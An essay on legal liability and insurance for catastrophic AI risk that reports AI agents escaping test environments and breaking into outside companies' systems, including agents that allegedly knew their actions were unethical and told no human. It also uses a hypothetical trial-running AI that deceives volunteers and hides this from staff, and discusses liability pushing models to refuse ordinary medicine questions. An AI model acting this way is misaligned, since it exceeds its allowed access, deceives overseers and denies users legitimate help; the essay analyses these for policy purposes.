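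Some of these measures would work where liability can't. An evaluator inside a lab might notice a danger before anyone has an injury to sue over, and an order to stop training can prevent an accident that the developer could never pay for. But the agency would need enough expertise to recognize dangerous training. Weil sees this need for expertise as the weakness of all such rules.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term usually describes an agency that ends up serving the companies it regulates, but critics also use it when large companies ask for rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The worry is reasonable, and smaller cigarette makers had a similar worry when Philip Morris supported federal tobacco regulation. Van der Merwe and colleagues also think a single agency is easier for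 companies to influence than courts in fifty states.

The details of these proposals matter more than who made them, though. A waiting period before using a much stronger model would mostly restrain the leading companies, including Anthropic. Costly tests required of every developer would mostly hurt small ones, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act place their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The charge of capture would be much stronger against a law that let the largest developers help write the tests and then protected them from lawsuits if they passed.

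## Charging AI developers for catastrophes that have not happened

Strict liability does little to restrain a developer that risks an accident it could never pay for, because the most it can lose is everything it owns. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes charging the developer earlier, in near-miss cases, where a model does a small harm that the developer can pay for but that could easily have become a catastrophe. The court would make the developer pay for the harm and add punitive damages for the catastrophe it had risked. The *Oregon Law Review* plans to publish the paper in 2027 as *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*.

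### From a 0.2% risk to a $2 billion award

Weil's usual example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from the staff. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 people, so compensatory damages come to $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so Weil would give each of the 100 people another $20 million.

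The sums are larger for human extinction. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that rate, 8 billion lives are worth $80,000 trillion, so a one-in-a-million chance of losing them all is an expected loss of $80 billion.

Weil gave Filan the example of a company whose AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making $100 billion. The company expects to gain $50 billion, so it goes ahead, although the expected loss to everyone else is $80 billion. If it expected to pay that $80 billion, it would wait until it could make the system safer.

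### Dividing the award among plaintiffs

Several people may sue over the same model, and some of their injuries will have little to do with a possible catastrophe. Weil gives a formula for each plaintiff's share, *S*, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

*S* = *N* × (*C*p / *C*t) × (*E*p / *E*a)

*N* is the expected uncompensable harm, which is $80 billion in the extinction example. *C*p is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and *C*t is the total payable harm from the model. *E*p measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. *E*a is the average of this measure across all the payable harm.

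Suppose a model causes $50 million of payable harm. Half comes from AI agents that deceive people, with a weight of 1, and half from bad medical advice, with a weight of 0.2, so the average weight is 0.6. A plaintiff who lost $5 million would get $13.3 billion in punitive damages if the loss came from deception and $2.7 billion if it came from medical advice. With five such plaintiffs of each kind, the punitive damages would total $80 billion.

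The weighting makes awards largest for the failures whose prevention would do most to avert a catastrophe. It also produces enormous windfalls, and Weil suggests sending part of the money to an AI safety fund.

### Changes to tort law

According to Weil's summary in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, current law falls short because punitive damages are hard to get and victims have to prove negligence.

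To deal with the first problem, Weil would treat training and deploying dangerous models as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that already covers explosives. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares the developer to the owner of a pet tiger, who has to pay if it bites a neighbor, even if the owner took reasonable precautions.

Weil thinks judges have the power to make this change but probably won't. Ramakrishnan points to two obstacles. Courts generally apply this kind of strict liability to people who use a dangerous thing, such as a gun, rather than to the company that sells it. And in the American Law Institute's latest summary of the law, an activity in common use can't count as abnormally dangerous, so the argument for strict liability will weaken as more companies build powerful models.

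The two law professors also disagree about whether strict liability is necessary. In a July 2026 manuscript, Weil argues that negligence law can't deal with behavior that nobody knows how to predict or prevent, because no court could name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless, just as it is careless to sell a drug too harmful for anyone to take. He found no case in which a developer had argued in its defense that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to prevent, and he thinks such a defense would invite punitive damages.

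Even if the developer was careless, the plaintiff has to show that the carelessness caused the injury, which can be hard because more testing might not have found the flaw. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax this requirement when it would defeat a whole category of reasonable claims. His example is a decision by Guido Calabresi, who wrote *The Costs of Accidents* before becoming a judge. Under that decision, if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it.

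Ramakrishnan seems to have the stronger argument about a model that steals or encourages suicide. But resolving their dispute would determine only who pays for the small harm. Weil also needs punitive damages to be available without proof of malice or recklessness, which courts now require. He would drop the requirement because a developer can create an uncompensable risk without being reckless. The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in the 1990s that punitive damages should depend on how likely a wrongdoer is to escape paying, but Weil concedes that courts did not adopt this approach. Legislatures could change the rule, but their tort reforms nearly always make it harder to sue.

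Another problem is that in almost every state, a family can sue over a death for the income and care it has lost, but nobody can recover what the dead person's life was worth to that person. A quick, painless extinction would leave no hospital bills and no surviving relatives, so a court that applied this rule strictly would set the damages at zero. Weil doesn't expect any court to do that, but he wants legislatures to correct the rule.

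### The Supreme Court's limits

Ira Gore bought a new BMW and later learned that the company had repainted it without telling him. An Alabama jury put his loss at $4,000 and awarded him $4 million in punitive damages, which the state's highest court cut to $2 million. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court held that even the reduced award was excessive enough to violate due process. It told courts to consider how blameworthy the conduct was, how the punitive award compares with the harm, and what civil penalties the law sets for similar conduct.

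The Court was more specific in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003). State Farm had refused to settle claims against a driver it insured, which exposed him to a judgment far above his policy limit. The Utah courts awarded him and his wife $1 million in compensatory damages and $145 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court rejected the punitive award and wrote that few such awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would satisfy due process.

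If a near-miss case produced $5 million in compensatory damages, a limit of nine times that amount would cap punitive damages at $45 million, less than 0.06% of the $80 billion in Weil's formula. Under that cap, a developer would pay in full only for an extinction risk below about 1 in 1.8 billion. In the clinical trial example, the same limit would cut each person's punitive damages from $20 million to $900,000.

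Courts can uphold punitive awards of more than nine times the compensatory damages. In 2011 a California appeals court upheld a punitive award of $13.8 million, about 16 times the compensatory damages, in Betty Bullock's case against Philip Morris. In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld an award 526 times the actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the plaintiff much more.

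*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) seems to limit how much that 1993 decision helps Weil, even though near-miss damages are also about harm that might have happened. The Court held that a jury may not punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, and explained that the potential harm in its earlier cases was harm to the plaintiff. Each plaintiff in a near-miss case would have lost only their own life in the catastrophe. If that life is valued at $10 million and the chance of losing it was one in a million, the expected harm to each plaintiff is $10.

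Weil thinks a statute might solve the constitutional problem by giving developers advance notice of what they could owe. That would address one of the Court's concerns, that companies should have fair notice of how severely a state may punish them. But a statute can't override the due process clause, and advance notice doesn't make an $80 billion punishment for a $5 million injury proportionate.

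A statute that avoided punitive damages would have a better chance in court. Courts give more latitude to amounts set by a legislature. In 2012 a federal appeals court upheld $222,000 in statutory copyright damages against a woman who had shared 24 songs online, without applying the limits from *Gore*. A legislature could set a similar schedule of damages for near misses, or have the state collect a penalty, though the Constitution also forbids excessive fines. Such a schedule would be cruder than Weil's formula, and a court might still reject payments in the billions.

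### Near misses in 2026

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its Claude models had entered three companies' systems (Zimmermann 2026, *Claude AI escapes isolated test environment, infiltrates three companies*). Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case. Meta also reported an incident (Tucker 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*).

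These incidents are good candidates for near-miss cases. The models broke into real organizations, though their developers didn't intend it, and the damage was limited. A more capable model that got into a hospital or a power company could do far more harm.

None of the direct victims, the organizations whose systems the models entered, appears to have sued for damages. The first lawsuit came on September 29 from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit that OpenAI's agents had not hacked. The group asked a San Francisco court to forbid OpenAI from entering other people's computers without permission, either directly or through its agents. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group did not ask for damages. To show an injury of its own, the group said its staff had spent dozens of hours briefing officials and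 the public about the incident. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit."

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the nonprofit's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said it had sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not. He suggested there were "structural reasons" for that. Companies in the same industry often depend on one another and may prefer not to sue. California's suit over the same attack seeks penalties for the state. Near-miss damages require a plaintiff who has suffered a harm that a court can compensate and who is willing to sue. None has come forward, though the chance of winning several billion dollars might well change a victim's mind.

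It would be fairly easy to prove what happened at Hugging Face, because OpenAI and METR, which evaluates AI models, both published reports. A California law that took effect in January 2026 also stops developers from using the defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. But the law does not impose strict liability, so the plaintiff still has to prove every other part of the claim. The nonprofit's claim relies on an anti-hacking law that covers people who "knowingly" enter a computer without permission, so OpenAI can answer that it did not know what its agents were doing.

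The nonprofit's complaint alleges that the agents had reached the internet by May 26, that OpenAI took the affected system offline on July 5 and resumed testing on July 7, and that the attack on Hugging Face began three days later. It also alleges that OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous hacking. If a jury believed all this, it might find OpenAI reckless, and a plaintiff seeking damages could then ask for punitive damages under current law.

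Recklessness would be harder to prove in Anthropic's cases. Its models had been told they were in a simulation, and a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. Such a mistake might well be negligent, but negligence alone doesn't justify punitive damages. Under Weil's proposal, a plaintiff would not have to prove either recklessness or negligence.

An ordinary tort claim would have other problems. Product liability probably doesn't apply when a company is testing a model for its own purposes, and negligence law usually doesn't compensate people who have lost only money. Ramakrishnan describes a model that keeps getting into someone's database, which does no damage but forces the owner to spend a lot on security. He thinks a court would have to create a new duty of care to make the developer pay. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports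 that existing law may not give a clear answer. Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open question, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

### What if there is no near miss?

Weil's proposal fails if a model's first serious accident is the catastrophe, which could happen if the model behaves well until it is capable of enormous damage. Weil replies that not every dangerous system would wait that long. Some would pursue only their immediate task, as in the clinical trial, and others would try something ambitious and fail. He adds that the proposal can work without a near miss, as long as developers think one will probably happen and take care to avoid it.

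The 2026 incidents support Weil's argument on hacking, since several leading developers had near misses within a few months. They are weaker evidence on biological weapons. If a model helps a terrorist who then fails to make a virus, nobody is hurt and there may be nothing to sue over. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) accepts that his proposal won't work for dangers that seldom give a warning.

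The charge can also be too low when a near miss is only moderately likely. Suppose a developer creates an $80 billion risk with a one-in-four chance of a near miss. If the court charges $80 billion whenever a near miss occurs, the developer expects to pay only $20 billion. To make up the difference, the court would have to charge $320 billion. Weil's formula gives that result if *C*t is the payable harm that the developer should have expected beforehand. But he suggests estimating *C*t from the harm the model actually did, which leaves the award at $80 billion.

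The developer also has to be able to pay the near-miss award. A company with $1 trillion could pay for an extinction risk of up to about 1 in 80,000. If the risk were 1 in 1,000, the bill would be $80 trillion, and cutting the risk to 1 in 10,000 would save the company nothing, because it couldn't pay $8 trillion either. Weil acknowledges that some risks would be too large to charge for even in a near-miss case. The proposal therefore gives the developers taking the largest risks the least incentive to reduce them.

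The proposal solves a real problem when the developer can pay the near-miss damages. Ramakrishnan imagines a company with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the other a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Under ordinary strict liability, the company loses everything in either accident, so it has no reason to prefer the safer release. Near-miss damages would be $10 billion for the safer release and $50 billion for the other.

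### Can a jury estimate the odds?

Most of the award depends on *N*, and there is no record of past extinctions from which to estimate it. Weil would have experts list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, then use tests to estimate whether the model was capable of each one and how likely it was to cause it. The total would be a minimum, since experts could miss some dangers. The jury would have to estimate the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it at the time, without raising the figure just because something later went wrong.

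The Hugging Face case shows how widely awards could vary. Suppose Hugging Face lost $5 million. OpenAI's expert might argue that the agents were only trying to get better test scores and would never have threatened anyone's life. The opposing expert could cite METR's report, which, according to the complaint, found that some agents recognized their actions were unethical and did not try to notify a human. The award would be $80 million if the jury put the chance of extinction at one in a billion, and $80 billion if it put the chance at one in a million.

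Weil argues that juries only have to be right on average, because a developer decides how careful to be before it knows which jury it will get. That is true if the developer can pay every award. But suppose the developer has $80 billion, and half of all juries would award $10 billion and the other half $150 billion. The average award is the correct $80 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $45 billion, because it can pay only $80 billion of the larger award.

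Weil rightly points out that regulators have to judge the same risks, so rules don't avoid the problem, but they usually require less precise estimates. An agency can decide that a $20 million test is worth requiring whether the chance of extinction is one in a million or one in ten million. A near-miss award, however, would be $80 billion at the first probability and $8 billion at the second.

### Preventing only the small failures

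A developer could respond by removing the failures that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger danger. For example, it might train its agents never to steal from strangers without learning what caused them to steal. Weil takes this problem seriously and relies on the weighting in his formula to control it. He wrote in an online exchange that the formula should put heavy weight on how closely the small harm and the large risk are linked.

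The formula helps when some lawsuits remain. If a developer eliminates 90% of the small harms and leaves the large risk untouched, the remaining plaintiffs divide the same $80 billion. But a developer that eliminates all the small harms pays nothing, as Weil acknowledges. The weighting can't fix this, because it only sets each plaintiff's share. It also has no effect if every injury is the same kind, since each plaintiff's weight then equals the average.

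This objection is probably stronger than the worry about juries. Developers already have good reasons to prevent small failures, such as keeping customers and protecting their reputations, so near misses may become rarer even if developers are not trying to avoid punitive damages. An agency could require tests for the larger danger itself.

### Rivals, foreign developers and governments

Weil's proposal charges a developer for the risk it creates, but winning a race can be worth more to the developer than to the world. Suppose winning is worth $200 billion to a company, and $150 billion of that is business that a rival would otherwise have won. The company would accept an $80 billion charge to win, although the world gains only $50 billion when this company wins instead of its rival. Weil agrees that a race in which the winner takes most of the market may need other policies.

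Developers might also move to countries with weaker liability. A foreign company that hurt Americans would still be liable, but the victims might be unable to collect if it had few assets in the United States. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries enforce each other's judgments. A government that ran its own AI program would often be immune from suit, and its officials would care more about politics than about damages. Most national rules have these gaps too.

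### Benefits to people who don't pay

A developer that pays for all the harm its model does, but receives only part of the benefit, may be too cautious. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm, it may train the model to refuse the question, even though most people who ask would benefit. Negligence law would make the developer pay only if answering was unreasonable.

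Weil's answer is for the government to subsidize the benefits directly. Ramakrishnan thinks a general subsidy wouldn't work, because the developer could take the money and still train the model to refuse. The subsidy would have to reward particular kinds of answers, and no agency is likely to manage that well.

The objection is convincing for everyday uses, and Weil's critics are right to resist strict liability for everything an AI system does. Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* would limit strict liability to physical harms, partly because, of the parties the law can deter, the companies that make and use AI can prevent harm at the lowest cost. The objection is much weaker for catastrophic risks. People outside OpenAI gained very little from the way it tested the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and the company could have run the same tests with better containment.

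Ramakrishnan thinks courts would struggle to define dangerous abilities if, as a compromise, strict liability applied only to those. A model that can find flaws in software, for example, can help people attack a hospital's computers or defend them.

### Reasons to stay ignorant and to gamble

Ramakrishnan raises two further problems, which apply to negligence as well as strict liability. The first is that liability can discourage a company from learning about its own risks. A test that reveals a danger may later help a plaintiff prove causation, and it shows that the company knew about the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. The company might also choose a riskier product because the harm would be harder to trace. If customers can use a model only through the company's own servers, there are records of its use, but if the company publishes the model for anyone to download, victims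 of a cyberattack may never be able to prove which model the attacker used.

Near-miss damages could make this problem much worse. A developer that discloses a $5 million accident may owe $5 million and perhaps some punitive damages under current law, but it might owe $80 billion under Weil's proposal. Anthropic found its first three incidents because it went back through its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure. A company that could owe $80 billion for an incident it found might decide not to review its tests.

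The second problem is that a company facing bankruptcy has little to lose by taking dangerous risks. Suppose a developer with $60 billion expects to lose an $80 billion lawsuit in two years. If it does nothing, it will go bankrupt. If it rushes out a dangerous new model with a one-in-five chance of earning $100 billion, it might survive, and if the model fails, its shareholders are no worse off than if it had done nothing. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law weakens this temptation, because a jury might hold the later recklessness against the company. But any liability large enough to threaten bankruptcy can create the temptation, and near-miss awards would often be that large.

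He suggests four laws that might help:

- A developer that loses a tort case would pay extra if it had failed to discover or disclose the harm, or had not taken reasonable steps to do so.
- It would also pay extra if it had not hired competent, independent experts to investigate that kind of risk.
- After a catastrophe, its directors and senior managers would be personally liable if the company had not hired such experts.
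- The company and its managers would face penalties if a catastrophe followed its failure to use a precaution that a comparable developer was using, and the precaution might have prevented it.

The second and third would probably work best, because a court can easily check whether a company hired outside investigators. The first works only if someone uncovers the harm that the company failed to disclose. Personal liability might make managers more careful even when their company is already facing ruin. But no executive could pay for a trillion-dollar accident, and liability could not be enforced if the accident destroyed the courts.

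Ramakrishnan himself doubts that these laws would be enough. In September 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous abilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 he thought they were appearing. He now wants the law to require frontier developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and to let independent experts or officials check that they do before anyone is hurt.

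## Insurance against AI catastrophes, 2024 to 2026

An insurer could do some of the investigating that Ramakrishnan wants the law to require. It sets its price before any accident, so it has a reason to find out how dangerous a developer's models are, and it can refuse to cover a developer that skips a precaution. A court has to wait until someone sues. So far, though, many insurers have excluded AI from their policies, and they sell very little cover for catastrophes.

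### What developers' policies cover

Trout's 2025 article on regulation by insurance describes three ordinary kinds of insurance that might pay when an AI model does harm. Technology errors and omissions insurance might pay if a coding agent puts a bug into a customer's software. General liability insurance might pay if an agent built into a physical product injures someone. A few cyber policies might pay if an agent creates a security hole.

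Few of these policies mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover, and a court may have to decide what it includes. Courts usually read an ambiguous policy in the customer's favor, and brokers expected existing policies to pay for most of the AI losses seen by 2025. Most insurers were still silent on AI in September 2026, and brokers had no clear standard to go by, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

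Trout says that existing policies almost certainly exclude acts of war, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so a developer whose model shut down a power grid would probably not be covered. A policy also applies a single limit to all claims that follow from one mistake, even if there are 50 lawsuits.

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026. It told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, 2026) and that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It also warned that the insurance industry as a whole might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe accident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic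 AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

Lawyers list every danger they can think of in IPO filings, because shareholders may sue over one that the company left out. But Anthropic's filing also contains firmer evidence than these warnings. Insurance did not fully pay for the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and the company has promised to cover some other parties' legal losses without a cap (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

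Insurers worry about one AI failure causing many claims at once, as well as about the size of a single claim. Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the insurance broker Aon, says in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* that insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that becomes a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies of $1 million each and expects 1% of its customers to claim, so it plans for $100 million in losses. If all 10,000 customers use the same model and one flaw hurts them all, the insurer owes $10 billion.

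### Writing AI out of the policy

In 2025 the insurer Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for liability policies for directors, professionals and people who manage money for others. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the exclusion removes cover for almost any use or development of AI, including a company's failure to detect AI-generated content it received.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for the industry, published optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. If a chatbot on the pressure cooker company's website told Dana that she could open the lid while it was hot, and she burned herself, the insurer would probably pay under an ordinary policy, but under the broadest exclusion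 the company would have to pay itself.

Darryl Smith of the law firm Clyde & Co calls the exclusions an important step, and *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that insurers have moved from "discussing to implementing" such terms. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* says some insurers have gone further than ISO and removed all cover when AI is involved. But in July 2026 Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO exclusions, did not know how many insurers were adopting them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expected most kinds of policy to get some version of the exclusions quickly. She also thought some insurers would charge extra for AI instead of excluding it, because a business that uses AI everywhere might switch to another insurer.

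Cyber insurance developed in a similar way. The law firm Fenwick points out that older policies did not mention hacking, that insurers then excluded it, and that they later sold separate cyber policies. If AI insurance follows the same course, the exclusions may lead to separately priced AI policies.

For now, AI exclusions have a mixed effect on safety. A company that loses its cover has more reason to be careful, but it no longer has an insurer with a reason to check its AI systems, and if it can't pay, its victims go uncompensated. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) focuses more on businesses that will put off using AI, and proposes four government interventions to build up the insurance market. Liability insurers excluded asbestos only after decades of claims. They are moving much earlier to exclude AI, which protects them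 but doesn't make a dangerous model safer.

### When insurance makes a firm more careful

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could gain from a law requiring developers to buy insurance. He discloses this and says the company did not fund his research. The connection is a reason for caution, although he argues that many kinds of compulsory insurance would do little for safety.

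In his framework, buying insurance creates moral hazard, which grows with the policy limit, but the insurer's discounts, inspections and conditions make the firm more careful. Suppose a developer ought to spend $100 million a year on safety and actually spends $60 million. Once insured, it might cut that to $40 million. Insurance has helped if the insurer then gets it to spend another $50 million, for a total of $90 million, but has done harm if the insurer adds only $10 million to the developer's spending, for a total of $50 million.

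A firm that is already careful enough therefore has nothing to gain in safety from insurance. Trout looks for reasons why AI developers might not be, and finds several besides a lack of assets and overconfident founders:

- Safety research is expensive, and rivals can copy the results, so each company pays for too little of it.
- In a race for customers, a company will work hard to stop its chatbot from making things up, but preventing a rare catastrophe wins it few sales.
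- An AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation, while each company counts only its own share of the damage.

All of these apply most strongly to catastrophes that hurt people other than the developer's customers. Trout sees much less room for insurers to help with everyday product failures, because unhappy customers already punish companies for those.

Whether insurers reduce risk by more than moral hazard increases it depends partly on whom they insure. An insurer with thousands of small customers can't afford to study each one. Industry insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. He also cites research finding that cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies more careless, while cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have reduced harm. This supports his focus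 on catastrophes, but companies had been spilling oil long before these studies, so insurers knew what to inspect.

### Could a $1.75 trillion company pay?

Trout found that the largest developers aren't clearly judgment-proof. He asked whether a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt them. He chose that amount because he thinks it is the most liability insurance a company can buy, even by combining several policies. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets and could pay. Some smaller developers could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were in between, because they might be able to raise the money from investors. Trout had previously argued, as Weil does, that inability to pay was the industry's main problem, but he changed his mind.

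Trout used a value of about $60 billion for Anthropic. The Associated Press reported that the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, November 19, 2026. At that value it could raise $20 billion by selling investors a stake of a little over 1%, so his conclusion looks stronger than when he reached it.

But a company's market value depends on what investors expect it to earn, and those expectations could collapse after a catastrophe. Customers might leave, and a government might order it to shut down its models. Suppose Anthropic's value fell by 95%, to $87.5 billion, before counting any damages. Raising $20 billion would then take about 23% of the company, and it couldn't pay $100 billion at all. It also couldn't count on profits, since it lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $16.3 billion. Even without a catastrophe, its shares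 fell below the offer price within a week and by December 4 stood about 45% above it, according to Fortune. Those prices imply that its market value ranged from under $1.5 trillion to about $2.2 trillion in just over two weeks.

Victims can collect only what a company is still worth after an accident, but its owners also lose the value the accident destroyed, and that loss can make the company careful. The $20 million precaution, for example, reduces the annual chance of a trillion-dollar accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. If the accident would wipe out a company worth $1.75 trillion, the precaution saves its owners an expected $158 million a year, so they should want it even if no victim could sue.

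So a very valuable developer has a much stronger reason to prevent a catastrophe than the $10 billion firm in the economic examples. But if its shares would collapse either way, that reason doesn't extend to precautions that would only make the accident smaller. The people in charge also have to believe that the danger is real. And $1.75 trillion is only about one part in 46,000 of the $80,000 trillion that human extinction would cost by Weil's figures.

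Trout adds that the standard model assumes a firm cares only about the money it has now. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. Nonfinancial motives could also make a company more careful. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance profit against the public interest. It also describes a trust that can choose a majority of the directors and whose trustees have no financial stake.

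Trout's doubt about Altman and Musk seems reasonable, but it also counts against his own proposal. If having $20 billion at stake wouldn't change what they do, a discount on an insurance premium probably wouldn't either. An insurer would have more influence if developers legally needed its approval to operate.

### One insurer for a few developers

Developers have little reason to buy catastrophe insurance, so Trout wants a law that requires them to. He warns that a badly designed law would waste the opportunity.

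A broad law might require every company that builds or uses AI to carry perhaps $100 million of cover against all kinds of harm. Several insurers would compete to sell it. Because each policy would be small, they would set a rough price and learn from claims whether it was right. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The largest developers could use a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Trout cites captives owned by Microsoft and by Google's parent, Alphabet. Premiums paid to a developer's own captive don't give outsiders a reason to inspect its models.

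Trout's proposal would instead cover only a few leading developers, and only for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, with much higher limits. The law would bar pure captives and encourage a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own together. He says mutuals account for nearly all the best-known cases of insurers improving safety. The members understand the technology, and each has a reason to watch the others because it helps pay for their accidents.

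The nuclear industry has such a mutual, but the comparison is imperfect. Utilities have mostly sold power in different regions, so they lose little by showing one another their safety problems, whereas AI developers would be opening their labs to direct rivals. There are also very few AI developers to share a loss. If five companies split a $20 billion loss equally, each would owe $4 billion.

Trout also warns that an insurer covering every developer could keep its claims low by keeping the industry's standards low, because courts in negligence cases look at industry practice. The insurer would want each developer to meet the standard, but research that raised the standard could cost it money. Strict liability removes this incentive, so Trout's plan would work best alongside it, but neither California nor New York has adopted strict liability for AI.

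The insurer would also become something like a licensing agency. If developers can't legally operate without cover, an insurer can stop a training run by refusing to cover it. That could work much better than a premium discount, but a mutual might hesitate to refuse one of its owners, and a stock insurer with five customers might hesitate to turn away a fifth of its business.

### The record of cyber insurance

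Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, doubt that insurers would regulate AI safety well. Their article *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) draws its lessons from cyber insurance, which insurers have sold for decades.

A liability insurer saves money when its customers lose fewer lawsuits, whether or not fewer people get hurt. After a data breach, for example, a company often has lawyers direct the investigation so that attorney-client privilege keeps the findings out of court. This can reduce what the insurer pays, but it makes it harder for others to learn from the breach, as Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods described in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2022). An AI developer's insurer might likewise prefer that nobody publish a report like METR's on the Hugging Face attack.

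Hackers also adapt, so last year's claims are a poor guide to this year's precautions. A company that improves its defenses may only divert attackers to another company. Insurers have struggled to coordinate against this, though two industry groups have begun pooling data on losses. Most cyber policies still have low limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophe. Terrorists who try to misuse a model would pose the same problem as hackers, and Trout agrees that insurers find it harder to reduce losses that someone causes deliberately.

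Kenneth Abraham and Schwarcz argue more broadly in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that competition discourages insurers from investing in their customers' safety. Suppose an insurer spends $10 million teaching a developer to contain its agents, which reduces the developer's expected claims by $15 million a year. A rival insurer that spent nothing can offer the developer a lower premium and take the business. The developer might even drop its insurance because it has become safer. An insurer that expects this won't spend the $10 million.

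Trout's replies explain much of his design. A developer can't drop compulsory insurance, and can't switch to a rival if there is only one insurer. He cites research on Swiss housing insurance as evidence that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialized insurers can be effective. Trout adds that a few large insurers do invest in modeling cyber risks and helping customers prevent them, and that stricter liability would leave lawyers less to argue about.

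These answers respond well to the argument about competition but less well to the one about secrecy. Strict liability still requires plaintiffs to prove causation, so the insurer would gain from keeping the evidence private. Lawmakers could reduce that problem by requiring developers to publish incident reports even if their insurers object.

### Pricing an accident that has never happened

Insurers have to model how a catastrophe might happen when it has no history of claims. They list the steps, estimate how likely each one is if the earlier ones have occurred, and multiply those probabilities.

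Suppose experts think an AI agent has a 10% chance each year of escaping from a test, a 1% chance of then getting into the controls of a power grid, and a 1% chance of then causing a $20 billion blackout. The chance of all three is 1 in 100,000, so the expected loss is $200,000 a year. If each step is ten times as likely, the chance is 1 in 100 and the expected loss is $200 million a year. A tenfold disagreement about each step can therefore produce a thousandfold disagreement about the price of insurance.

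Insurers usually respond to such uncertainty by refusing to sell cover or by charging a lot. Trout thinks they might charge more than 10% of the policy limit each year to cover an AI catastrophe, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for a typical cyber policy. At 10%, a $20 billion policy would cost $2 billion a year, or about 6% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026. That price would mostly reflect what the insurer doesn't know. It would make a developer more careful only if the insurer lowered it when the developer took precautions.

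Trout reviews how insurers have handled other rare disasters and finds that they did fairly well when they knew what kind of event to expect. Nuclear insurance and life insurance against pandemics have been profitable, and cyber insurance has been profitable overall. But the September 11 attacks and the long COVID-19 lockdowns surprised insurers, who suffered heavy losses on policies covering terrorism and business interruption. After the 2001 attacks, affordable terrorism insurance disappeared until the government stepped in. Trout concludes that simply alerting insurers to a danger helps a great deal. In the 1990s, for example, publicity about the Y2K computer bug led insurers to exclude it from coverage and press customers to fix their systems.

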